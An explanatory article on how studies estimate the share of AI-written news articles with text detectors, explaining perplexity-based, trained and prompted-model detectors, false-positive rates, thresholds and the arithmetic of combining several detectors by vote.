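# Measuring AI-written news with several text detectors, and how the detectors are tested

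## What is measured, and the error rates involved

Studies of AI-written news estimate what percentage of published articles came from a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT. Researchers rarely know how a particular article was written, so they run thousands of articles through a detector, a program that gives each text a score or label for how likely it is that AI wrote it. Some run several detectors, together called an ensemble, on the same texts and combine the outputs by a fixed rule.

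These studies try to estimate the prevalence, the true percentage of articles that are AI-written. They measure the flagged share, the percentage that the detector or ensemble labels as AI-written. The two figures differ because detectors miss some AI-written articles and flag some human-written ones, and one figure is sometimes several times the other.

### Why researchers work from the text alone

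Trusting News, an American project on trust in journalism, found in 2024 that 94% of the people it surveyed wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI, according to WYSO's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026). The Local Media Association's *How news audiences feel about AI use by newsrooms* (2026) puts the figure at 97.8% among more than 1,400 local news readers, but they had answered invitations from their own newsrooms, and about half were 65 or older.

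Newsrooms have a reason to keep quiet all the same. In a second Trusting News survey, 42% said they were less likely to trust a story after seeing a disclosure. Disclosure does seem to be rare: Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, checked 200 flagged articles from as many newspapers and found no disclosure by the author in 193. (A flag is not proof, so a few of those authors may have had nothing to disclose.)

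Newsrooms clearly use AI tools. Engineers interviewed for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) said their organisations use language models to write or edit articles and to produce weather summaries. Ozdemir (2026), in *From Perceptions To Evidence*, cites a survey of British journalists in which 56% used AI at work at least once a week and 10% used it for first drafts. These findings describe journalists and their employers, and don't show how many articles involve AI. Many publishers could not supply that number. In a Press Gazette survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, reported in AOP's *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool enabling editors to check for AI-generated content*, 63.5% said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use.

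A byline does not settle whether a person wrote a news story. Deck (2026), in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, reports on an investigation by the local site Billy Penn, which found at least three journalists whose author pages listed stories they had not written. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell which were written by language models and which by humans. Detectors instead measure statistical patterns in the wording.

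### From a collection of articles to a percentage

The collection of articles limits what the results can describe. Russell and colleagues took most of their articles from news feeds, the lists of new items that websites publish for other software to read. Of the 6,175 newspaper web addresses on their starting list, only 1,528 were reachable and had a working feed. The collection also leaves out print-only papers.

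A downloaded news page contains menus, footers, advertisements and subscription prompts as well as the article. Software removes these before the text goes to a detector, but anything it misses can affect the result. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, scored 5.1 million webpages and found that wrong flags clustered on particular sites, which is consistent with site templates triggering the detector. Researchers also often exclude very short texts, because detectors are less accurate on them. Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, excluded articles under 150 words.

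Each remaining text then gets a score, commonly a number between 0 and 1. To count the AI-written texts, the researcher chooses a threshold, the score at which the detector starts flagging texts as AI-written. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) flagged every webpage that scored 0.2 or more. Pew Research Center explains in the essay's methodology that it chose 0.2 because the free detector's results at that threshold came close to those of a commercial detector from the same developer. Visokay and colleagues used the same free detector and chose the score at which it flagged 1% of a set of human texts.

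Commercial detectors often return a label, so the vendor sets the threshold. Two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, label texts as human, AI or mixed, where mixed means written partly by a person and partly by AI. Researchers again decide whether to count mixed texts. Ansari and colleagues left them out, while Russell and colleagues counted them, and they made up 43% of the articles in the total. Two studies' figures for the "share of AI-written news" can therefore measure rather different things.

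An ensemble needs a rule as well. Ansari and colleagues flagged an article only when at least two of their three detectors did.

To measure how often the detectors' verdicts are wrong, researchers need texts whose origin they know. For a human control sample, they mostly use texts published before AI writing tools were in common use, which they assume people wrote. Ansari and colleagues tested their detectors on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017. For a known-machine sample, researchers produce the texts themselves with AI. Ozdemir, who studied Turkish newspapers, had ChatGPT rewrite or revise about 1,800 news articles from 2021.

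The error rates from such samples can be used to correct the flagged share towards the actual prevalence. Visokay and colleagues made this correction, while Bestvater and colleagues published the uncorrected share.

### The error rates, in counts

To illustrate the error rates, suppose a researcher collects 10,000 articles. Unknown to her, a language model wrote 500 of them and people wrote the other 9,500, with no mixed texts, so the prevalence of AI-written articles is 5%. She scores every article with one detector and tries two thresholds.

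| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, flagged | 450 | 350 |
| AI-written, not flagged (misses) | 50 | 150 |
| Human-written, flagged (wrong flags) | 190 | 19 |
| Human-written, not flagged | 9,310 | 9,481 |
| **All flagged articles** | **640** | **369** |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Flagged share | 6.4% | 3.7% |

Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags. At the lower threshold it is 450 out of 500, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 190 out of 9,500, or 2%. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, here 98%. Sensitivity is calculated only from the 500 AI-written articles and the false-positive rate only from the 9,500 human-written ones, so neither depends on how common AI writing is, provided the kinds of text stay the same.

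The flagged share mixes the two groups. At the lower threshold it is 6.4%, which is too high because the 190 wrong flags outnumber the 50 misses. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the wrong flags to a tenth and triples the misses, so the flagged share drops to 3.7%, which is too low. The two errors cancel at some threshold in between, but the researcher does not know where that threshold is, and it would change with the mixture of articles.

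Accuracy, the percentage of all texts a detector classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. At the lower threshold, accuracy is 97.6%, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 95%.

### Why news is a hard case

Some outlets publish very little AI writing. If a language model wrote only 50 of the same 10,000 articles, a prevalence of 0.5%, the same detector at the lower threshold would flag 45 of them along with 199 human articles. The flagged share would be 2.4%, almost five times the true share, and four in five flags would be wrong. At the higher threshold, 35 flags would be right and about 20 wrong. The flagged share would then be 0.55%, close to the true 0.5%, even though people wrote more than a third of the flagged articles.

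Russell and colleagues' detector flagged 0.7% of news articles, excluding opinion pieces, at three national newspapers. That figure is credible only because the detector flagged very little human text, about 0.1% of opinion pieces from before December 2022.

Ozdemir's Turkish results are weaker evidence. The classifier flagged between 1.3% and 3.6% of articles, depending on the newspaper and year, or about four to eleven of the roughly 300 articles in each group. The rate did not trend upward from 2023 to 2026. The same classifier labelled 97.9% of its 360 test texts correctly, an error rate of about 2%, so a newspaper that never used AI might well produce the same numbers. The test figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the reported precision and recall imply a higher combined score than the one given. Ozdemir interprets the average of 2.5% as real use of ChatGPT, but acknowledges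 that the articles' origins were unknown and that a failure of the classifier on new material could also explain the pattern.

Software wrote news long before language models did. The older programs use templates. Someone writes the sentences once, with gaps, and the program fills the gaps from a data feed with details such as a company's quarterly profit, a final score or tomorrow's high temperature. *How can AI agents support journalists' work?* (2025) gives the example of the Associated Press's automated earnings reports, which researchers had studied by 2018. Earnings, weather and sport suit this method because the facts arrive as numbers.

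Detectors can flag templated text, such as a weather forecast from 2015, that no language model produced but that nobody composed sentence by sentence either. Among the flagged items from radio and broadcast stations, Ansari and colleagues noticed some that looked like weather-forecast templates or subscription advertisements. These are false positives if the study set out to count the output of language models, but arguably not if it set out to count news without a human writer. Language models are now used in the same genres, as in the engineers' weather summaries, and weather had the highest average AI score of any topic in the audit by Russell and colleagues. A flagged forecast from 2025 may therefore come from a chatbot or from a template that has run unchanged for a decade.

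### A percentage for many articles, a verdict on one

The positive predictive value is the probability that a flagged article really is AI-written. In the table it is 450 out of 640, or 70%, at the lower threshold and 95% at the higher one. With only 50 AI-written articles, it is 18% at the lower threshold. The same detector produces all three values, which differ only because of the threshold and the mixture of AI-written and human-written articles. Someone judging a single flagged article usually does not know that mixture.

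A researcher who has the whole collection and knows the error rates can correct for false flags and misses, and so estimate that about 500 articles are AI-written without learning which ones. Other methods estimate the AI share of a whole group without judging individual texts. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) tested one on scientific papers from before language models. It gave 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for others, when the right answer was close to zero. The researchers treated these figures as bias in the method and adjusted their later estimates accordingly.

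This method is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. A larger collection reduces random error but does not correct a mistaken false-positive rate. When Visokay and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of human texts from a test set, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only webpages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Someone who relied on the 1% rate would have attributed an extra 3.5% of human-written English pages to AI, however large the collection.

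There is no adjustment to make for a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing its winning story after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the prize had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case. Russell and colleagues make no claim about who wrote any of the articles they flagged.

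Better detectors reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose language models to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 documents known to be written by humans. The team also tested it on 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, and it flagged 0.5% of them, or about four. Nobody can independently verify who wrote those four, so we can't tell whether Gemini or Pangram was wrong.

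## How a single detector scores a text

Most detectors used on news are either zero-shot or trained. A zero-shot detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and needs no labelled examples of AI writing. A trained detector is a classifier fit to many texts labelled as human or AI. A simpler method, asking a general-purpose model such as Gemini who wrote the text, became competitive in 2026. Ansari and colleagues ran the zero-shot detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, as well as the commercial detector GPTZero. Russell and colleagues relied mainly on Pangram, a trained commercial detector.

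### Perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A chatbot writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step. A zero-shot detector runs the same calculation on a finished text and looks up the probability the model assigned to each token in it.

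Take the sentence "The council approved the budget", and treat each word as one token. The probabilities here are invented.

| Word | Probability, given the words before it | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| council | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| approved | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| budget | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| **Average** | | **2.12** |

The values in the last column are larger for less likely words. Their average is the log-perplexity of the text, here 2.12. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 8.3, so each word was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among about eight equally likely words. If the council had approved the capybara, and the model had given "capybara" a probability of 0.0001, the log-perplexity would be 3.68 and the perplexity about 40.

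Text from language models tends to have low perplexity. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to how models learn. A model trained on the writing of millions of people favours statistically likely words, while an individual chooses words to express a meaning in a particular context.

Perplexity alone is a mediocre detector, though. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) tested it on human and ChatGPT-written news articles, using the open model Falcon-7B. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it caught 65% of the ChatGPT articles. One cause is that the detector has the article but not the prompt that produced it. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer had a log-perplexity of 2.20 under Falcon, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a detector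 based on perplexity would classify it as human. Conversely, "4, 5, 6" after "1, 2, 3" has a very low perplexity whoever writes it.

### Binoculars

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, corrects for subjects that are hard to predict in any hands. It uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version with further training in following instructions. The score is a ratio:

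score = log-perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

log-perplexity = −(1/L) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ)

log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v) log q(v)

Here L is the number of tokens, xᵢ is the token at position i, and v runs over the whole vocabulary. p and q are the probabilities that Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, respectively, assign to a token given the preceding text. The numerator is the log-perplexity of the text under Falcon-7B-Instruct. The denominator is the log-perplexity that Falcon-7B-Instruct would give, on average, if Falcon-7B had picked the next token at every position. It estimates how unpredictable a machine's choices would be at the same positions.

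Human text averages a score of about 1, and machine text scores lower. Binoculars flags anything below 0.901. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so its log cross-perplexity must have been about 3.0. Many next words are plausible in that passage, so both models spread their probabilities widely, and log cross-perplexity rises along with log perplexity. On the same news articles, again at a 0.01% false-positive rate, the ratio of the two caught 95% of the ChatGPT texts. Cross-perplexity alone caught 4%, so it is useful only as a baseline for perplexity.

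The ratio does not prevent false positives on formulaic human prose. Suppose a market report reads "shares rose 3", and both models give "percent" a probability of 0.7 and "points" 0.3. The expected value in the denominator is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20, or 0.61. A writer who chooses "percent" adds 0.36 to the numerator, so the ratio at that position is 0.58. Over a long text, a writer who chose "points" three times in ten would average a ratio of 1. Stock phrasing uses the most likely word nearly every time, so a text made of it scores as machine-written even if a human wrote all of it.

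Hans and colleagues found this with famous texts that language models have largely memorised. The US Constitution had a log-perplexity of 0.67 and a log cross-perplexity of 0.88, which gives a score of 0.76. Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech scored 0.81. Three of the eleven famous texts fell below the threshold. The team did not test weather reports or earnings stories, but these repeat conventional wording in much the same way. Ansari and colleagues found weather templates among their flagged articles, which fits this explanation. Strings of random tokens score much higher, about 1.35 on average, so stray codes left after a web page is cleaned would probably push a score towards human.

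### Fast-DetectGPT

Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar comparison by subtraction. Its predecessor, DetectGPT, produced about a hundred slightly reworded versions of a text and checked whether the model rated the original as more probable than the rewordings. Each rewording needed its own run of the model. Bao and colleagues keep the original text as the context and draw alternative tokens at every position, by default 10,000 alternatives for the whole passage. One run of the scoring model is then enough to score them all. The detector then computes

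d = (log p(x) − μ) ÷ σ

where log p(x) is the total log-probability of the actual tokens, μ is the average of the same total over the alternatives, and σ is its standard deviation. The result, d, is the number of standard deviations by which the real text is more probable than the alternatives. Bao and colleagues call it conditional probability curvature, because a machine-written text sits near a peak of probability with the alternatives lower down around it. In their tests machine text had values around 3 and human text values near 0. A job that took DetectGPT about 22 hours took the new method 4 minutes.

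If the same model draws the alternatives and scores them, −μ is the total entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread. The numerator is then the log-probability of the text plus that entropy. As with Binoculars, an odd subject lowers the log-probability and raises the entropy. Fast-DetectGPT also shares Binoculars' weakness, since a person who keeps choosing "percent" gets a positive score.

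### Where zero-shot detectors fail

Both methods use a substitute for the model that wrote the text, because only OpenAI can run ChatGPT's own calculation. This works because language models share much of their training data and tend to make the same choices, but the methods become less accurate the more the substitute differs from the author model. On short stories, Fast-DetectGPT detected 87% of ChatGPT's texts with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. To detect 89% of GPT-4's texts, it needed a threshold that wrongly flagged up to 10% of human texts.

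Binoculars has the same problem, and its results vary widely even for a single model. It detected 89.57% of the GPT-4 answers in a public dataset. When Hans and colleagues collected new answers in March 2024 using prompts from that dataset, it detected 54 of 129 (42%) from GPT-4 and 125 of 129 (97%) from Google's Gemini Pro.

*On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) cites a benchmark in which Binoculars reached an AUROC of 55.15% on text from Claude and at least 88% on text from several other models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one, so 50% is no better than guessing. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2025) tested seven open detectors, including Binoculars, on unfamiliar kinds of text and with prompts meant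 to evade detection. In some settings, sensitivity (the share of AI texts caught) was as low as 0% at a 1% false-positive rate.

The Falcon models are weak outside English, and Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of only 15% for Binoculars on non-English text. They ran it only on English pages because its results in other languages did not justify the computation.

### How Pangram learns

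Developers build a trained detector by adjusting a neural network until its output matches the labels on example texts, each marked as human or AI, so they do not need a formula for what AI writing is like. The difficulty is to stop the network from learning something irrelevant. If the human examples are restaurant reviews and the AI examples are essays on climate change, the network can get every label right by learning the topic.

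Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company, Pangram Labs, avoids this. They began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, including 500,000 news articles. For each human text used in training, they had a language model write a counterpart on the same subject and of about the same length, which they call a synthetic mirror. For a review, the prompt gives the star rating, business name and word count. For an essay, the model first proposes a title for the human essay and then writes a new essay under that title. Some prompts include the original's opening sentences, which pulls the model towards the author's style and makes the example harder to classify. Emi and Spero also remove phrases like "Sure, here is an essay" so that the classifier doesn't learn to look only for those.

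More examples of this kind stopped helping after about 40,000 for each type of text. Even with 100,000 per type, accuracy never went above 98%, apparently because most examples were too easy to teach the network anything. So Emi and Spero retrained the classifier on its own mistakes:

1. Train a first version on 360,000 texts.
2. Run it over the large pool of human documents and collect texts that it wrongly flags, up to 80,000 in a round.
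3. Have a language model write a mirror for each of these.
4. Add the wrongly flagged texts and their mirrors to the training set and train again.
5. Repeat until the classifier stops improving.

The procedure searches only for human texts wrongly flagged as AI, so it mainly lowers the false-positive rate. On documents kept out of training, the rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% overall and from 0.55% to 0.001% on news. Emi and Spero held back about 4 million of the 28 million documents. If news made up the same share of those as of the whole pool, they tested about 71,000 news articles, so the 0.001% probably represents about one wrongly flagged article.

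Those documents also came from the same collections as the training texts. Emails were a harder test because Emi and Spero initially left them out of training. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the messages in a large archive from the energy company Enron. After they trained it on most of the archive, it made no errors on 1,000 emails they had held back. (A table in the same report gives 0.00% for email before any such training, which is inconsistent with the 0.8% figure.) A trained detector can therefore be far less reliable on a type of writing that its developers did not include in training. Emi and Spero also note that OpenAI withdrew its trained detector in 2023 because it was not accurate enough.

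Pangram 4 is the current generation of the detector. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, a false-negative rate of 0.3396% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These figures must come from different tests, because a detector with those error rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.996. The free Pangram model that Visokay and colleagues used is a separate, smaller model, made by further training Llama-3.2-3B, an open language model from Meta.

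### From segments to one label

According to Russell and colleagues, who used version 2, Pangram processes a short text in a single pass. For a longer text, it moves a window along the text, gives each segment a probability of being AI-written, and then produces an overall confidence score and one label.

The detector uses more labels than the three that studies usually report. Russell and colleagues grouped "Human" and "Unlikely AI" as human, and "AI" and "Highly Likely AI" as AI. Their "mixed" group contains "Mixed", "Possibly AI" and "Likely AI". The last two indicate uncertainty and do not necessarily mean that a human and an AI both wrote the text. Some of the mixed articles that the study counted as AI use may therefore be ones that the detector could not classify with confidence.

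The developer's model card for *Pangram 4.1*, the latest version, describes what the detector is for. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the card puts AI translations and reference sections outside the detector's scope and warns that text extracted from PDF files may contain artefacts. The exclusion of AI translations matters for newsrooms that translate agency copy with AI.

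### What is public about GPTZero

GPTZero began as something close to a zero-shot detector. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) describes an early version that calculated perplexity with a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and also measured burstiness, the standard deviation of perplexity from sentence to sentence. People tend to mix predictable sentences with unexpected ones more than language models do, so low burstiness counts as a sign of AI.

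The company has since moved to a trained classifier, which *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) says goes through a document sentence by sentence. Its staff published a technical paper in 2026, but the program is closed. Outside researchers send it texts and get back a label and scores for individual sentences. In 2024 Emi and Spero found that the exported results left out the probabilities behind the label, so nobody outside the company could change the threshold.

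Tests by others suggest that GPTZero works better on news than on most other genres. Bao and colleagues tested it on sets of 150 texts and found an AUROC of 0.98 for GPT-4's news texts and 0.83 for its stories. They suspected that the company had trained it mainly on news. Emi and Spero, who were testing a competitor's product, reported that GPTZero missed 10% of AI texts and wrongly flagged about 2% of human ones. The version they tested is now more than two years old.

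### Asking a general-purpose model

For years, asking a language model whether a text was AI-written did not work. Researchers who tried this with ChatGPT found that its answers leaned towards one label whatever the text, and that trained detectors did better. Desai and colleagues asked 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 the same question. GPT-4o, from August 2024, identified who wrote the prose of a text with 55% accuracy, on a measure where giving the same answer every time scores 50%. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. Accuracy rose closely with the models' general ability.

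In a study published in December 2026, each model received one document and the same instructions, with no web access and no reference texts. It had to list and quote the features of the document that pointed to a human or an AI, weigh them, and then estimate the AI share of the prose from 0 to 1. The team counted an estimate of 0.5 or more as AI and asked for a separate judgement on who had come up with the ideas.

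The team tested ten of the models on a full collection of texts from 24 public benchmarks, including news, student essays, fiction, peer reviews and Wikipedia. After the team removed documents that some model had not answered or whose labels were ambiguous, 36,427 remained, of which 16,149 were fully AI-written and 11,689 fully human. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, level with Pangram 4.1. Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts and Pangram flagged none, which is too few errors to rank the two. With one wrong flag in a sample that size, Carbon's true rate could be as high as about 0.05%.

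The study's co-authors include Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs and a researcher at Google DeepMind, so both of the leading detectors were connected to it. The results for models from other companies are similar, so favouritism towards Google is an unlikely explanation. The table shows results on a smaller sample of 229 fully human and 287 fully AI-written documents, and the cost of processing 1,000 documents averaging 751 words.

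| Detector | Human texts judged human | AI texts caught | Cost per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 96.5% | $195.31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 95.8% | $54.51 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 96.5% | $92.76 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.6% | 96.9% | $11.21 (batch price) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 98.6% | $12.52 (batch price) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6% | 89.5% | about $2 |
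| Pangram 4.1 | 100% | 96.5% | $376 |

The Pangram price is the list price of 5 cents per 100 words, and large customers may pay less. OpenAI and Google charge less for jobs that can wait. At OpenAI's standard price, GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $27. A study of 100,000 articles of this length would cost about $37,600 with Pangram at the list price and $1,250 with GPT-6.1 Sol in batches. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are free apart from the cost of the computer that runs them.

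Prompted models can use information that the other detectors ignore, and this can mislead them. In 9.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts, a date in the text was given as the reason it must predate AI writing tools. When the model used the same reasoning on human documents that an AI had rewritten, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. News articles are full of dates, and human control samples consist of old articles, so a model that relied on dates would do very well on the control sample and worse on the recent articles being studied. Desai and colleagues tested this by changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents. At most four verdicts changed for Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, about as many as when they ran the same prompt twice, so the effect seems small in those models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was less stable, with 30 changed verdicts on who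 had the ideas.

The benchmarks are public, so the models may also have been trained on some of the texts. The team therefore also tested them on stories and news articles from after the models' training. Accuracy on the stories was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

*CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of social media posts about disasters, uses another way to get a score from a prompted model. It adds the probabilities that the model answers "AI" and "HUMAN", and the score is the share of that total belonging to "AI". This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which an open model provides.

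### Why length matters

A longer text gives any detector more evidence, but the effect on the score depends on the method. The Binoculars score is a ratio of two averages, so extra tokens make it less noisy but do not make it larger. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars detected a larger share of AI-written texts as length increased, though length alone gave little indication of whether a text was human. They used at most the first 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) of each document, so their results for news do not cover the later parts of long articles.

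Fast-DetectGPT adds up log-probabilities over the whole text. The gap in the numerator of its formula grows in proportion to the text's length, while the standard deviation in the denominator grows only with the square root of the length. A text with the same tendency throughout therefore scores twice as high when it is four times as long. In the invented market report, choosing "percent" once gives a score of 0.65. Twenty-five such choices give 3.3, about the typical score for machine text, and a hundred give 6.5. This helps to detect AI-written articles, and Bao and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with length. However, the score of a slightly formulaic human text also rises with length, so a threshold chosen on short passages can produce more wrong flags on long ones.

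When a trained detector scores a text in segments, a longer article has more chances of a wrong flag. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written segment in 1,000, and errors in different segments are unrelated, a human-written article of ten segments has about a 1% chance of at least one wrong flag. The effect on the final label depends on how the detector combines the segment results. Very short texts give a classifier little information.

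Desai and colleagues tested how length affects a harder task, in which prompted models name the person who wrote a story. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, with about thirty stories in each group. Longer texts are probably also easier to classify as human or AI, but the size of the effect could be quite different. They also cost more to check, because model providers and Pangram charge by the amount of text.

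### Setting the threshold

To fix a false-positive rate in advance, a researcher scores a set of texts known to be human-written and ranks them from most to least machine-like. With 10,000 such texts, a threshold just below the hundredth-highest score flags 100 of them, a rate of 1%, and a threshold just below the highest score flags one, a rate of 0.01%. She then applies her chosen threshold to texts known to be AI-written, and the share it flags is the detector's sensitivity. Setting every detector to the same false-positive rate is the fairest way to compare them. Emi and Spero did this at 1% for Pangram and its competitors, except for GPTZero, whose own labels they had to use.

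Measuring a very low false-positive rate requires a very large sample of human articles. The news test of Hans and colleagues contained 2,500 human articles, so a rate of 0.01% would amount to a quarter of an article. Their sensitivity of 95% was therefore measured at a threshold where Binoculars flagged none of the human articles, and the true false-positive rate at that threshold could be as high as 0.1%.

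Hans and colleagues set the standard Binoculars threshold of 0.901 differently, choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on reference sets with equal numbers of human and machine texts. That value is sensible if half the texts are AI-written, but if only one article in twenty is, the most accurate threshold would be stricter. The developers also recommend a second threshold for a low false-positive rate, so a news study that uses Binoculars needs to state which one it applied.

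A threshold gives the intended false positive rate only on texts like those used to set it. When Visokay and colleagues moved from benchmark texts to old webpages, the free Pangram detector flagged several times the intended 1%. A study of news therefore needs a threshold set on news articles of similar length, preferably from the same outlets.

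## Combining several detectors

Detectors often disagree about the same article, so a study that runs several needs a rule for combining their outputs. The simplest rules label an article AI-written if any detector flags it, if a majority do, or only if all do. Other rules average the outputs, give some detectors more weight than others, or fit a further model to the scores. With the three detectors that Ansari and colleagues used, the share of human articles wrongly flagged could be about 3% or practically zero, depending only on the rule.

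### The false-positive rate of a vote

Take three detectors, A, B and C, which wrongly flag human-written articles at the rates a, b and c. Assume conditional independence, which means that among articles of the same true origin, one detector's errors give no information about another's. The probability that A and B both flag a particular human-written article is then a × b. A two-of-three vote wrongly flags the article in four situations, which exclude one another:

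| Detectors that flag the article | Probability |
|---|---|
| A and B, but not C | ab(1 − c) |
| A and C, but not B | ac(1 − b) |
| B and C, but not A | bc(1 − a) |
| All three | abc |

The sum is ab + ac + bc − 3abc + abc, so the false-positive rate of the vote is

ab + ac + bc − 2abc

If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human articles and their errors are independent, a majority vote wrongly flags about 0.03%. Requiring all three to agree gives abc, or 0.0001%, where a, b and c are the detectors' false positive rates. Accepting a flag from any of them gives 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), or about 3%.

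The formula also shows how one bad detector affects the vote. If C flags everything, c is 1 and the formula reduces to a + b − ab, the rate at which at least one of A and B flags an article. If C never flags anything, it reduces to ab, because both A and B must flag the article. The same formula gives the sensitivity of the vote when a, b and c are the shares of AI-written articles that the detectors catch.

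### The Penn State study

Ansari and colleagues applied a two-of-three vote to more than 40,000 articles published between 2020 and late 2024. About 16,900 were opinion pieces from 25 outlets in the United States, Britain and Canada, including major titles such as the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, local papers such as the *Aspen Times*, and college papers such as the *Harvard Crimson*. The others came from 3DLNews, a collection of articles from newspapers and broadcasters.

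The three detectors were chosen because they did best among several candidates tested on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017. Binoculars labelled 99.96% of the articles correctly (about 7 wrongly flagged), GPTZero 99.88% (about 20) and Fast-DetectGPT 97.03% (about 505).

Every article in this test predates ChatGPT, so "human" was always the correct label, and a program that labelled everything human would have scored 100%. The test therefore measures only specificity, and the paper reports no test of sensitivity on articles known to be machine-written. The detectors could have missed half of the AI-written articles in the main collection, and these figures would be the same.

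The paper also gives no false-positive rate for the vote itself, although running the vote on the same 17,000 articles would have measured it. The three separate rates do set limits on it. With a = 0.0004, b = 0.0012 and c = 0.0297, the products are:

- Binoculars and GPTZero: 0.00000048
- Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT: 0.0000119
- GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT: 0.0000356

They add up to 0.000048, and the 2abc term is too small to matter. If the errors were independent, the vote would wrongly flag about 0.005% of human articles, or roughly one of the 17,000.

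The errors may overlap more than that. If GPTZero flagged every article that Binoculars flagged, and Fast-DetectGPT flagged every article that GPTZero flagged, the vote would wrongly flag GPTZero's 20 articles, or 0.12%. If Binoculars and GPTZero flagged entirely different articles and Fast-DetectGPT flagged all of them, the vote would wrongly flag 27 articles, or 0.16%. This is the maximum, because an article with two flags must have at least one from Binoculars or GPTZero.

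All of these rates are far below Fast-DetectGPT's 2.97%, but Binoculars alone had a rate of 0.04%, so on this sample the vote would have produced fewer wrong flags than Binoculars only if the detectors' errors were fairly independent.

In the main collection, the share of articles flagged as AI-written first rose noticeably in the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Comparing 2020–2022 with 2023–2024, Ansari and colleagues found that the share rose 10.07-fold at local outlets and 8.63-fold at college papers, with a weaker trend at major outlets. Within 3DLNews, newspapers had the largest increase, and the share at radio stations also rose noticeably.

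Multiples like these can rest on very few articles. The paper lists 2,475 local opinion pieces for 2020–2022 and 1,352 for 2023–2024. Two flagged articles in the earlier group and eleven in the later one would give a 10.07-fold rise. For the college papers, one flagged article out of 2,271 and three out of 789 would give an 8.63-fold rise. These are the smallest counts that fit, but larger counts in the same proportions, such as 4 and 22 for the local papers, fit equally well.

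If the true counts are near that minimum, the local share rose from about 0.08% to 0.8%. At the worst-case error rate of 0.16%, the vote would wrongly flag about four of the 2,475 earlier articles and two of the 1,352 later ones. Errors could explain all of the early flags but are unlikely to explain eleven later ones, so the rise at local papers would be real if the vote makes no more errors on local opinion pieces than on the *Washington Post*. Three flags at college papers would be weak evidence, since errors alone would produce one or two at the same rate.

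The flagged weather templates and subscription advertisements show a weakness in this vote. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both tend to score stock phrasing as machine-written, and they are two of the three voters, so the vote can label a formulaic human text AI-written even if GPTZero classifies it as human. These two are the least likely pair to make independent errors, and the paper does not report how often their errors coincided.

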